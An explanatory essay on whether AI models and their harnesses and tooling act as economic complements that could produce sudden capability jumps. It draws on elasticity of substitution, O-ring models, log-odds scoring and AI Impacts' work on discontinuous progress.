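# Do better AI models and better tools together cause sudden jumps in capability?

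## Models, tooling and complementary inputs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, browse the web and read the results. How well it performs depends on at least two things that people improve separately, the model itself and the software, tools and computing environment around it. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one raises the gain from more of the other. If models and tools are complements, progress in one may do little until the other improves too, and an ability could then appear suddenly without a sudden advance in either. This possibility matters for forecasting AI progress. It also matters for testing whether a system has dangerous abilities, since a test with poor tools may miss what the same model can do with good ones.

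### One task in two harnesses

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, describe a small case that has most of the problem in it. The task was to move a piece of text to the left in an image. They gave it to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and ran the model in two different harnesses. A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent by managing its prompts, tool calls, memory and retries. (Many authors call it a scaffold.)

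In both runs the model sent a script to GIMP, a free image editor, but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for input. PI, a lean harness, sets no default time limit on commands, and the model had not set one either. The call never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. The other harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, which the model traced to the missing quit command. It then found the finished image already on disk, checked it pixel by pixel and passed 11 minutes after starting.

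This is a single pair of runs, and luck played some part. The frozen command happened to have written its output before it hung, and two earlier crashes in the openJiuwen run had already given the model error messages to learn from. But it is clear enough that the harness supplied a signal, the model supplied the repair, and neither would have been enough alone. A model too weak to spot the missing command would presumably have gained nothing from the timeout, and Kimi K3's skill at spotting it did not help in PI.

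The same five-minute timeout that complements a model's skill at diagnosing errors can also substitute for the habit of guarding against them. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Li and colleagues also tested, set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in PI. A default limit in the harness adds little for a model with that habit. One answer therefore probably won't cover all tooling.

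### Model, harness and tooling

The model is the trained network alone, with its weights (the numbers set during training) fixed. Both runs used the same model, Kimi K3. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness as three procedures that take turns with the model. The first builds the context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model receives at each step. The model responds with an action. The second procedure carries out the action, collects the result and updates the record of events so far. The third determines whether to stop or repeat the cycle. An agent is one model paired with one harness, and a score applies to the pair. In the GIMP case, the decisive difference was in how the harness carried out an action and what result it sent back.

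Other authors divide the harness more finely. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues include written skill documents, calls to other models, and majority votes over several attempts at the same problem. The exact list matters less than the fact that everything on it can change without changing the model's weights.

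Tooling is the wider term, covering everything outside the model that the model works with: the harness, the tools, the interfaces and the computing environment. GIMP is part of the tooling but not the harness. In one group of Wang and colleagues' medical tasks, an agent must handle jobs such as a denied insurance claim by moving between a patient-records system, an insurer's portal and a fax portal. The agent could not finish that job without the portals, however good its harness.

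The border between model and tooling also moves over time. Guo and colleagues describe developers training planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the model's weights, where harness code used to do this work. An apparent improvement in the model can therefore be something the harness already did, which makes it hard to credit progress over several years to one or the other. Comparisons at a single date, with the weights fixed, avoid this problem.

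### Two meanings of "complement"

Economists use the word in two senses that people easily run together. The older one goes back to Francis Edgeworth in the nineteenth century. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, state it this way: activities are complements if doing more of some of them increases the returns to doing more of the others. For smooth quantities this is a condition on a second derivative. Write Y for output, M for the quality of the model and T for the quality of the tooling. M and T are complements in Edgeworth's sense if

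$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial M\,\partial T} > 0,$$

so that the extra output from slightly better tooling grows as the model improves. Call this a positive cross-effect.

Milgrom and Roberts show that complementarity can be defined without calculus, so the concept applies to harnesses even though they don't vary continuously. It only requires knowing which model is stronger and which harness is better. Four runs, pairing each of two models with each of two harnesses, are then enough to measure the interaction effect, which is the gain from switching to the better harness with the stronger model minus the gain from the same switch with the weaker model. If the effect is positive, the two inputs are complements, and improving both yields more than the sum of the gains from improving each alone. Each change alone can even make results worse while both together make them better, which is how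 Milgrom and Roberts explain why foreign firms that copied single features of Japanese management so often failed.

The other sense concerns how easily one input can stand in for another. Hold output fixed and give up a little tooling. Some extra model quality has to make up for it, and as tooling gets scarcer, each further bit usually costs more model quality to replace. The elasticity of substitution measures how gently that exchange rate worsens. If it is high, a good model can make up for poor tools almost indefinitely. If it is low, it cannot. Most arguments on the subject use a function in which the elasticity is the same everywhere, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function:

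$$Y = \left(aM^{r} + (1-a)T^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Here a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the model, r is at most 1, and σ is the elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same function to AI research, with computing power and thinking as the two inputs. It follows the usual convention that inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

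At r = 1 the function is a weighted sum, aM + (1−a)T, and the inputs are perfect substitutes with infinite elasticity. As r approaches 0 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, $M^{a}T^{1-a}$, with an elasticity of exactly 1. As r falls towards minus infinity, output approaches the smaller of M and T. In that limit the inputs combine in fixed proportions, with an elasticity of 0, and more of the plentiful input adds nothing to output.

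For example, suppose a is one half, and M and T are each either 1 (poor) or 4 (good). In every case, output is 1 when both are poor and 4 when both are good.

| Elasticity σ | r | Gain from good tooling, poor model | Gain from good tooling, good model | Highest output that any model could reach with poor tooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 1.5 (150%) | 1.5 (60%) | no limit |
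| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 (125%) | 1.75 (78%) | no limit |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 1 (100%) | 2 (100%) | no limit |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.6 (60%) | 2.4 (150%) | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | 0 (0%) | 3 (300%) | 1 |

Every row except the top one has a positive cross-effect: the good model gains more from good tooling than the poor model does. That includes the row with an elasticity of 2, where the inputs count as substitutes. This is no accident of the numbers. For two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* derives a formula that links the two senses. Rearranged, it reads

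$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial M\,\partial T} = \frac{1}{\sigma Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial T}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side is positive, so the cross-effect is positive at any finite elasticity σ. A better model shrinks the percentage gain from tooling if σ is above 1 and enlarges it if σ is below 1. As the last column shows, poor tooling caps what even an unlimited model could achieve only if σ is below 1.

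*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) provides a recent example of the gap between the two senses. It models an economy in which AI and human labour have an elasticity of substitution of 2, and so count as substitutes, yet more AI raises the value of an extra hour of work, and with it the wage. This result holds only while the elasticity between physical capital and the combination of labour and AI stays above roughly 0.67. Below that, more AI lowers the wage. A third input can therefore determine whether more of one input raises or lowers the value of another. Agents also have inputs beyond the model and its tools, such as the computing budget for a run.

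In *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, Stern (2008) classifies ten elasticities from this literature and concludes that "there is no one true elasticity of substitution". For models and tools, a positive cross-effect is a weak condition. An experiment in which stronger models gain more points from a better harness would fit every row of the table except the top one. The more dramatic claim that a missing tool holds back even an excellent model requires an elasticity below 1, which takes stronger evidence to establish.

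The elasticity also depends on the units chosen for model quality and tooling quality, and neither has a natural unit the way coal has tonnes. Suppose M and T are both squares of some other measure that seems just as reasonable. An elasticity of 2 in the original units is then infinite in the new units, even though no actual agent has changed. The CES function is still a good way to state an argument about agents precisely, but a particular number for σ deserves much less trust.

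### Why the scale of measurement matters

The choice of units is also a problem for output, and a more serious one because experimenters face it every time they compare two harnesses. Benchmarks usually report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100.

Suppose a new harness triples every model's odds of success, where the odds are successes divided by failures. A weak model that solved 10% of the tasks has odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, a score of 25%. A middling model goes from 40% to 67%, and a strong one from 90% to 96%. The gains are 15, 27 and 6 percentage points. Although the harness has the same effect on the odds each time, someone comparing the weak and middling models would conclude that better models gain more from it, while someone comparing the middling and strong models would conclude that they gain less.

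A common remedy is to work in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale the hypothetical harness adds the same amount, about 1.1, to all three models' scores, so the interaction effect is zero. Gundlach and colleagues transform their benchmark scores this way because a step from 94% to 95% often reflects a larger gain in underlying ability than a one-point step near the middle. In log-odds, the step from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as large as a step from 50% to 51%.

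Economists met the same difficulty long ago. Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, recall that Samuelson, Hicks and others rejected the Edgeworth definition because relabelling output can turn a positive cross-effect negative, even when it preserves every ranking. In the row with an elasticity of 2, for example, good tooling adds 1.25 to the poor model and 1.75 to the good one, so the inputs look like complements. If we take square roots of all the outputs, both gains become 0.5. If we take logarithms instead, the gains become 0.81 and 0.58, and the inputs look like substitutes. Chambers and Echenique also prove that, over a finite set of options, if more of either input always gives a better result, then some relabelling makes the inputs complements. They were writing about consumers' preferences, but the proof also applies to a table of benchmark scores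 in which better models and better harnesses always score higher.

A few findings hold however the scores are rescaled. When Li and colleagues moved two models from a harness called OpenHands to one called PI on the same 63 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 fell from 36 solved to 19, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 31 to 38. Because the switch hurt one model and helped the other, no rescaling can make its effect uniform. This shows an interaction between model and harness, but not yet complementarity. Calling them complements in Edgeworth's sense requires first ranking the models and the harnesses, and here the stronger model depends on the harness and the better harness depends on the model.

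Studies that report how much of the variation in scores comes from interaction leave the same gap. Wang and colleagues define the interaction for a model-harness pair as its average score minus the score predicted from the model's overall average and the harness's overall average. They then square these differences and add them up, which discards the sign. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance on their medical tasks. That share is substantial, but it is equally consistent with stronger models gaining more, weaker models gaining more, or particular models suiting particular harnesses.

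Log-odds also have weaknesses. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, and near those extremes a small change in score moves them a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model in the comparison by Li and colleagues, solved 2 of the 63 tasks in one harness and 6 in another. Its odds more than tripled on a difference of four tasks, with one counted run per task. Percentage points are also the better measure for some purposes, such as when a company wants to know how many more of its bug reports an agent will fix. Log-odds are still the better default for testing whether models and tools reinforce each other, though a result that holds on both scales is much stronger evidence.

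### What counts as a jump

A large improvement counts as a jump only if it goes well beyond the existing trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have needed to get there. AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. For AI agents, months are often a more convenient unit. If the best score on a benchmark has been rising by 2 points a month and the next month's system scores 14 points higher, that step equals seven months of progress and puts the system six months ahead of trend.

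Applying the definition takes judgment, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because someone has to decide how to extend the old trend. Whether a break appears can depend on the scale used. A system whose log-odds rise by exactly 1 each quarter, starting from a score of about 2%, will score roughly 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in the following quarters. A straight line through the first few percentages would make the later ones look like a break, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

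That example is a steep but continuous rise rather than a true break. In a true break, one step lands far above the trend, and there are no intermediate points to measure. In a steep rise, frequent enough testing would find those points. Feedback can also produce a steep rise. AI Impacts notes that if AI systems helped to improve AI systems, each step might be only a little faster than the last, but the result could still feel like a discontinuity to the people living through it. The distinction matters a great deal when deciding how often to run tests, though it may not be much comfort to someone with a week to respond.

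Other rises look sudden only because of gaps in measurement. A benchmark may be new or run only once a year, or nobody may have cared about the ability until a system turned out to have it. AI Impacts excludes measures that nobody was trying to improve, as well as measures that start from zero, since the first unit is an infinite increase. Testing a model in only one agent can also make a rise look sudden. An evaluator who had tested Kimi K3 on the image task only in PI would have recorded a failure. After a switch to openJiuwen, the ability would have seemed to appear overnight, although the weights had not changed. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could score with the best available tooling, and closing it can look like a jump in ability.

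Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what is measured. Boats may improve smoothly for centuries, then become able to reach the next island in a single year. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold and doubts that it produces many jumps in the things people care about most. If crossing a threshold is worth a hundred times more than falling just short of it, developers will spend up to nearly a hundred times more to cross it, so value for money need not jump. This argument assumes that developers can see the threshold coming, which is less clearly true for AI agents than for boats.

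### Three views

There are three competing views of what this implies for AI. The first is that a missing complement produces jumps, because model improvements that don't yet show in results build up while the tools lag, and the right tool then releases them all at once. The reverse can also happen, where tools improve while the model lags. The second view also starts from low elasticity, but concludes that progress stays gradual, because an agent can improve no faster than its scarcest input, which usually improves bit by bit. The third view is that better models make tooling matter less, since a capable enough model can do for itself what a harness used to do for it.

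The first two views agree on the shape of the production function but disagree about whether the scarce input arrives all at once or in small steps. The third view disputes that shape. Gundlach and colleagues say future models might build whatever tools they need on the spot, but think it more likely that scaffolds will stay important or become more so. Different views may also be right about different kinds of work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that elaborate harnesses mainly made up for weaker models when the job was to fix a reported bug, and mainly amplified stronger ones on open-ended work across a whole codebase.

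## The case that a missing complement produces jumps

A missing complement could produce a jump in several ways. Improvements can accumulate with little effect until a bottleneck is removed, small gains in reliability can compound over a long task, and some changes help only when people make them together. Some of these mechanisms produce only a steep rise, though, rather than a true break.

### Slack behind a bottleneck

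In the extreme case of fixed proportions, output equals the smaller of model quality and tooling quality. If the model improves from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8 while tooling stays at 1, output stays at 1. If tooling then goes from 1 to 8, output rises eightfold at once, with no further change in the model. Slack is the model improvement that had not yet shown up in output. If the model had been doubling every year, three years of its progress would show up in one step.

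The same change in tooling would not have raised output at the start, when the model was also at 1. While tooling is the scarce input, multiplying its quality by k multiplies output by k or by M/T, whichever is smaller. Slack therefore limits the size of a jump, but a jump occurs only if tooling improves a lot at once. If tooling instead rises from 1 to 2, then to 4, then to 8, output rises in the same steps.

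Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, but a weaker effect remains without them. Here is the same exercise using the CES function with equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity σ | Output as the model goes through 1, 2, 4 and 8, with tooling at 1 | Output once tooling reaches 8 | Size of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 8 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 1, 1.5, 2.3, 3.7 | 8 | 2.2-fold |
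| 1 | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 | 8 | 2.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8 | 8 | 4.5-fold |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8-fold |

Every row starts at 1 and ends at 8. With a lower elasticity, more of the rise comes at the end.

So a lot depends on whether tooling ever improves in big steps, and sometimes it clearly does. The default time limit that rescued Kimi K3 in the image task is either there or not, and so is a login to an insurer's portal. A developer can rewrite a harness in days and send it to everyone who uses an existing model, while a new model takes months to train. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, one model's score rose sharply after a change of harness.

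Developers probably wouldn't keep improving a model built for one job if the improvements didn't show. But the leading developers train general models, which make money wherever the tools are already good. If programming has good tools and insurance claims do not, developers will keep improving the model for programming. Some of the added skill presumably carries over to insurance claims, where nobody can see it yet. This seems the most likely way for a lot of unused capability to build up.

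Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought models had a good deal of ability they could not use because they were "hobbled", for instance by having to answer a hard question immediately or by having no computer to work with. He called removing such limits "unhobbling" and counted it as a source of progress alongside more computing power and better algorithms. His examples included tools and scaffolds, but also reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that changes the model's weights. Some of the gains he attributed to unhobbling therefore come from changes to the model rather than from better tools.

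Aschenbrenner also expected that economic value might rise somewhat discontinuously. He argued that fitting an early AI system into a company's work takes a lot of effort, so many companies might still be doing that when a system arrived that could use a computer as a remote employee does. This argument is closer to the view that better models make tooling matter less, because the bottleneck disappears when the model no longer needs the complement.

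### Small gains over long chains

Slack is about an input that holds everything else back. Multiplication can make two inputs valuable to each other without any single bottleneck. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his theory after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind destroyed it. In his model, a product takes n tasks, and each has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that survives a worker's performance of that task on average. A q of 0.95 might describe a worker who ruins the product 5% of the time, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

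$$Y = nB\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i,$$

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the others go well. As Kremer points out, halving quality in just two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, cuts production by 75%. Nor can a firm make up for poor quality with numbers, since two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

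An agent's work has a similar structure. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps, and that a step succeeds only if the model chooses the right action and the tools carry it out properly. If each fails on 5% of steps, independently of the other, the chance of finishing the whole task is (0.95 × 0.95)^50, or about 0.6%. These are the chances after cutting one failure rate or both to 1%:

| | Tools fail on 5% of steps | Tools fail on 1% of steps |
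|---|---|---|
| Model fails on 5% of steps | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Model fails on 1% of steps | 4.7% | 37% |

Better tools multiply the success rate by (0.99/0.95)^50, or about 7.9, with either model. A better model multiplies it by the same factor with either set of tools, so improving both multiplies it by about 62. In percentage points, better tools add 4 for the weaker model and 32 for the stronger one, which looks like dramatic complementarity. In log-odds, the gains are 2.1 and 2.5, so most of the interaction disappears.

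Since the two reliabilities multiply, this is the Cobb–Douglas case, with an elasticity of 1. In the CES function, that elasticity meant a good enough model could make up for any tools, but here it cannot, because reliability stops at 100%. A flawless model whose tools fail on 5% of steps still finishes the task only 7.7% of the time.

The result is different again if we measure the length of task the agent can complete half the time. (A time horizon measures this in skilled-human working time instead of steps.) The agent that started at 0.6% can manage about 7 steps. Improving either the model or the tools raises this to 11, and improving both raises it to 34. Better tools lengthen the weaker model's tasks by about two thirds and triple the length of the stronger model's. If we measure each input by the average number of steps between its failures, length is almost exactly a CES function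 of the two, with an elasticity of 0.5. The same chain can therefore have an elasticity of 1 or 0.5, depending on what we measure.

None of this produces a true break. If both failure rates fall together from 5% to 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, success on the 50-step task rises from 0.6% to 1.7%, 4.8%, 13% and 37%. Success nearly triples with each drop, so a plot of its logarithm would be close to a straight line.

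Longer tasks don't make the rise any more abrupt either. If the failure rate per step halves at regular intervals, going from 10% success to 90% takes a little under four and a half halvings for both a 50-step task and a 5,000-step task, though the longer task starts its rise later. With a halving every six months, the rise would take a bit over two years.

### When errors can be repaired

The chain above underestimates how often real agents succeed, because in it every mistake is fatal. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers notice a spoiled item and stop spending effort on it. Agents can often repair the damage instead. In the image task, the harness detected a frozen command and the model worked out what had gone wrong. Repair requires both the harness and the model, so the share of errors that an agent recovers from is roughly the share that the harness reports multiplied by the share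 of those that the model can fix.

Suppose the model and the tools each fail on 5% of steps in the same 50-step task. If the harness reports 30% of errors and the model can fix 30% of those reported, the agent recovers from only 9% of its errors and finishes the task 1.0% of the time. Raising one of these rates to 90% increases the completion rate to 2.5%, while raising both increases it to 39%.

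Error reporting and repair skill complement each other much more strongly here than in the plain chain. Better error reporting multiplies the success rate by about 2.6 for the model that is poor at repairs and by nearly 16 for the one that is good at them. The gains in log-odds also differ greatly, at about 1.0 and 3.2. If the model couldn't fix any errors, better reporting would produce no gain on any scale.

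The numbers are invented, and whether the success rate jumps still depends on how detection and repair improve. If they rise gradually from 30% to 90%, the success rate climbs steeply but continuously. But a developer can switch on error reporting in a single release, which could improve detection suddenly. One setting will rarely catch most kinds of error, though. A time limit, for example, catches frozen commands but not wrong answers that arrive promptly.

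### Changes that pay only together

The discussion so far has assumed that the inputs improve on their own schedule. In practice, people choose when to change them, and complementarity can lead people to wait and then make all the changes at once. In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) studied the move from mass production to flexible factories, which make many products, respond quickly to orders, and combine advanced equipment with new forms of organisation. They wanted to explain why these features appeared together.

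Suppose a factory earns 10 with its old machines and old schedule, 8 with new machines only, 9 with a new schedule only, and 15 with both. A manager who tries one change at a time will give up on each, because each alone lowers earnings, while trying both at once raises them by 5. Neither Milgrom and Roberts's definition of complements nor their method for such problems requires calculus, so the method can handle cases in which a small change in prices shifts the best plan to a very different combination.

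Companies that use AI agents may face similar choices. Letting an agent change a live system is risky without automatic tests, but building the tests may not be worth the trouble if the agent isn't allowed to change anything. A company could reasonably put off both for a long time and then do both in the same month.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a mechanism that works even when automation quality improves smoothly. Its model multiplies the qualities of the tasks, as Kremer's does, but has one worker divide a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay explaining the model, calls this the focus effect.

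A small example shows how it can lead a firm to automate tasks in bundles. Say a job has four tasks, and a worker who splits the day evenly does each at quality 1, for an output of 1. A machine can do any task at quality θ, for a rent of 1.5 units of output per task. When θ is 1:

- Automating one task gives the worker a third more time for each of the other three, so output is (4/3)³, or 2.37. After rent that leaves 0.87, which is less than the original 1.
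- Automating two tasks doubles the time for each of the other two, so output is 4. After rent that leaves 1, and the firm breaks even.

The firm should automate nothing when θ is just below 1. When θ is just above 1, it should automate two tasks, but still not only one. Output then rises from 1 to 4, although the machines have hardly changed.

The firm's profit changes gradually, however, because the firm switches at the point where the two plans are equally profitable. This fits AI Impacts' argument that value for money need not jump at a threshold even when performance does. The combined system's output still quadruples at the switch, and that is the relevant change when testing for dangerous abilities, because those tests are meant to find out what the system can do.

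Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result from the time people spend checking an AI system's work. When AI does several consecutive steps, a person needs to check only the final output, but if any step fails, the whole run has to start again. The expected human time is therefore the time for one round of prompting and checking, divided by the probability that every step in the run succeeds.

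Suppose, with numbers like those in the paper's example, that two neighbouring steps each take 8 units of time by hand, and that one round of prompting and checking takes 6. If AI succeeds at a step with probability q, using it on one step alone takes 6/q on average, which is faster than doing the step by hand only when q is above 0.75. Giving it both steps takes 6/q², against 16 by hand, which saves time once q passes about 0.61. Improvements in AI therefore save no time until q reaches that threshold, where both steps switch to AI at once. Total time again changes smoothly through the threshold, but every further improvement reduces it.

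Demirer and colleagues also looked for this pattern in data on which work tasks people already give to AI. Those tasks come in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, they were also more likely to go to AI where the neighbouring steps did. This is decent evidence that the steps depend on each other. But the data cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether companies switch suddenly as AI improves.

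*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that automating a task is worth more to a firm when it is the last one left in a job, because only then can the firm do without the worker. A reader commenting on the essay infers that, in a job of 20 tasks, firms may wait until other people's technology covers 19 of them, then automate the last and replace the worker almost overnight. This prediction is rather bold because it assumes that the first 19 tasks get automated elsewhere without much effect on the job.

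### The last missing skill

The same idea has a longer history in arguments about AI as a whole. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested that general intelligence might be like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He was thinking of mental faculties, but a missing external tool could have the same effect.

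*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay comparing the two sides of this debate, finds that technologies tend to jump in two situations. In the first, a technology cannot work at all until every piece is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. In the second, so few people are working on a problem that one group can make several advances in quick succession. The second situation does not fit AI as a whole, which attracts far too much effort, but it may fit tooling for some neglected line of work, where one well-funded company could deliver years of overdue improvements in its first product.

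In the essay's first situation, an AI system has good perception, language and learning but is bad at managing its own thinking. MIRI's researchers would expect it to be far less capable than a system that was good at everything. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects continuous progress, would expect it to be fairly capable anyway. In economic terms, they disagree about the elasticity of substitution.

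AI Impacts describes a version of this argument called "uneven skills". To replace a person at a task, a system has to reach a minimum level in every skill the task requires. Skills improve at different rates, so by the time the slowest one is good enough, the others may be far better than a person's. For example, a car that can drive itself safely in all conditions might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve abruptly when such cars became common.

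The main objection is that people can use the parts of a system that already work and supply the rest themselves, without waiting for the complete system. AI Impacts notes that self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation, because human drivers already navigate by computer. Similarly, before coding agents were common, programmers copied code from a chatbot into a terminal, ran it, and pasted the error messages back, doing the harness's job by hand. The model's skill at fixing errors was already useful and visible before anyone automated the loop.

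How well a person can fill in for a missing complement depends on the gap. If each exchange takes two minutes, a person can carry a 50-step task through in under two hours. A 5,000-step task would take about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time copying and pasting. Some gaps cannot be filled at all. AI Impacts gives the example of a computer that reacts very fast but cannot drive safely. A human driver cannot do the steering and still get the benefit of the computer's reaction speed. The same would be true of an agent whose main advantage was working on thousands of problems at once.

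People also fill gaps only at a human level. Suppose a task needs four skills in fixed proportions, an unaided person has 1 in each, and an AI system has 8, 8, 8 and 0.5. The system alone produces 0.5. With a person covering the fourth skill, the pair produces 1, and the system's other skills remain mostly unused. The objection therefore applies to the step from 0.5 to 1 but not to the possible rise from 1 to 8. That rise will be sudden only if the system's fourth skill improves suddenly. If that skill passes through 2 and 4 on its way to 8, output does too, as it did with tooling.

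AI Impacts also argues that uneven skills should matter whenever one kind of process replaces another. This happens all the time, but large discontinuities are rare, so the mechanism cannot produce them often. The organisation considers the argument for jumps answered unless everyone has missed a pattern of them or AI is different for some reason. Speed and scale might make AI different, because a human helper cannot preserve them. That makes the argument most plausible for long or fast work without people in the loop, and rather weak for work in which someone is willing to help the system.

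### Steady progress across a threshold

Another argument is that steady improvement can produce a jump without any sudden advance, because a machine can go from worse than its rivals to better in a short time. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrates this with horses and chess. Engines improved steadily for two centuries after the first steam engines, around 1700. Then, by his figures, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength and predicts results from the gap between two ratings. Jones says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later.

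These examples show how a smooth trend can surprise people who watch only the outcome they care about, but they are weaker examples of jumps. A fall of 90% in twenty years is about 11% a year, and an annual count of horses would have shown the decline early on.

The chess figures aren't quite consistent either. Under the Elo formula, with draws counted as half a win, going from a 90% score to a 10% score takes a swing of about 760 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about fifteen years, not ten. AI Impacts found a jump in chess ratings in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress, which would roughly make up the difference. If that is the explanation, part of the suddenness in Jones's example came from an actual jump in the programs' strength rather than from the threshold.

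It is also unclear how far the comparison with horses extends to people. AI Impacts considers whether overtaking humans could be a threshold of this kind, since so much of the economy depends on being competitive with them, but finds the idea weak. People vary widely in skill, and a machine's advantage over them varies by task, so it will overtake different people in different jobs at different times. Horses, by contrast, mostly just pulled or carried loads.

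A single input that improves steadily can cross a threshold on its own, but complements affect when the crossing can happen. Suppose a company will hand over a 50-step task only once an agent completes it 90% of the time. If the tools fail on 1% of steps, even a perfect model completes the task only about 60% of the time, so the company will keep waiting however good models become. If the tools' failure rate then drops to 0.1%, a perfect model succeeds 95% of the time, and the company can hand over the task immediately.

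## The case that the scarcest input keeps progress gradual

The low elasticity that lets slack build up behind a bottleneck can also make progress slow and steady. Suppose model quality and tooling both start at 1 in the CES function, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, and that model quality doubles every year while tooling improves by only 10%.

| Year | Model | Tooling | Output | Growth in output over the year |
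|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.21 | 1.86 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.33 | 2.28 | 23% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.46 | 2.68 | 18% |

The model gets sixteen times better in four years, but output less than triples. Growth keeps falling towards 10%, the rate at which tooling improves.

At any moment, output grows at a weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates. With this elasticity, the model's weight is T/(M + T), which falls from one half at the start to about 8% after four years. By then, even a model of unlimited quality would raise output only from 2.68 to 2.93. With an elasticity of 2, the model's weight would rise instead, output would reach 6.8 after four years, and its growth would climb towards 100% a year. The slowdown therefore depends on an elasticity below 1 and on tooling that continues to improve slowly however far the model gets ahead.

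### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out the same logic for whole economies. He calls the scarce inputs weak links, an idea also found in Kremer's O-ring theory. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

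In the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, output is a CES function of many tasks with an elasticity of 0.3. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks themselves are complements. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at some group of tasks. With an elasticity below 1, those tasks then stop limiting output, and all the others still do. Output rises by the factor

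$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where s is the share of total income that went to those tasks beforehand. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely good software would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of the economy. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by less than a fifth, at an elasticity of 0.3. Even at a share of 95%, the formula gives only a 3.6-fold rise.

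These results depend heavily on the elasticity, since the exponent grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 partly on studies of capital and labour, and partly on what the economy pays for computers. The share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, while computing power kept growing enormously. With an elasticity below 1, we would expect the share to fall, just as the model's weight fell from a half to 8% in the example above. In this kind of model, the share can still rise when computers take over new tasks faster than they get better at old ones. The figures are decent evidence that computers have complements, but they reflect both effects, so they don't give a precise elasticity.

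Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth explodes only once machines take over the last weak links. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of a last gear, except that automating those last tasks takes decades.

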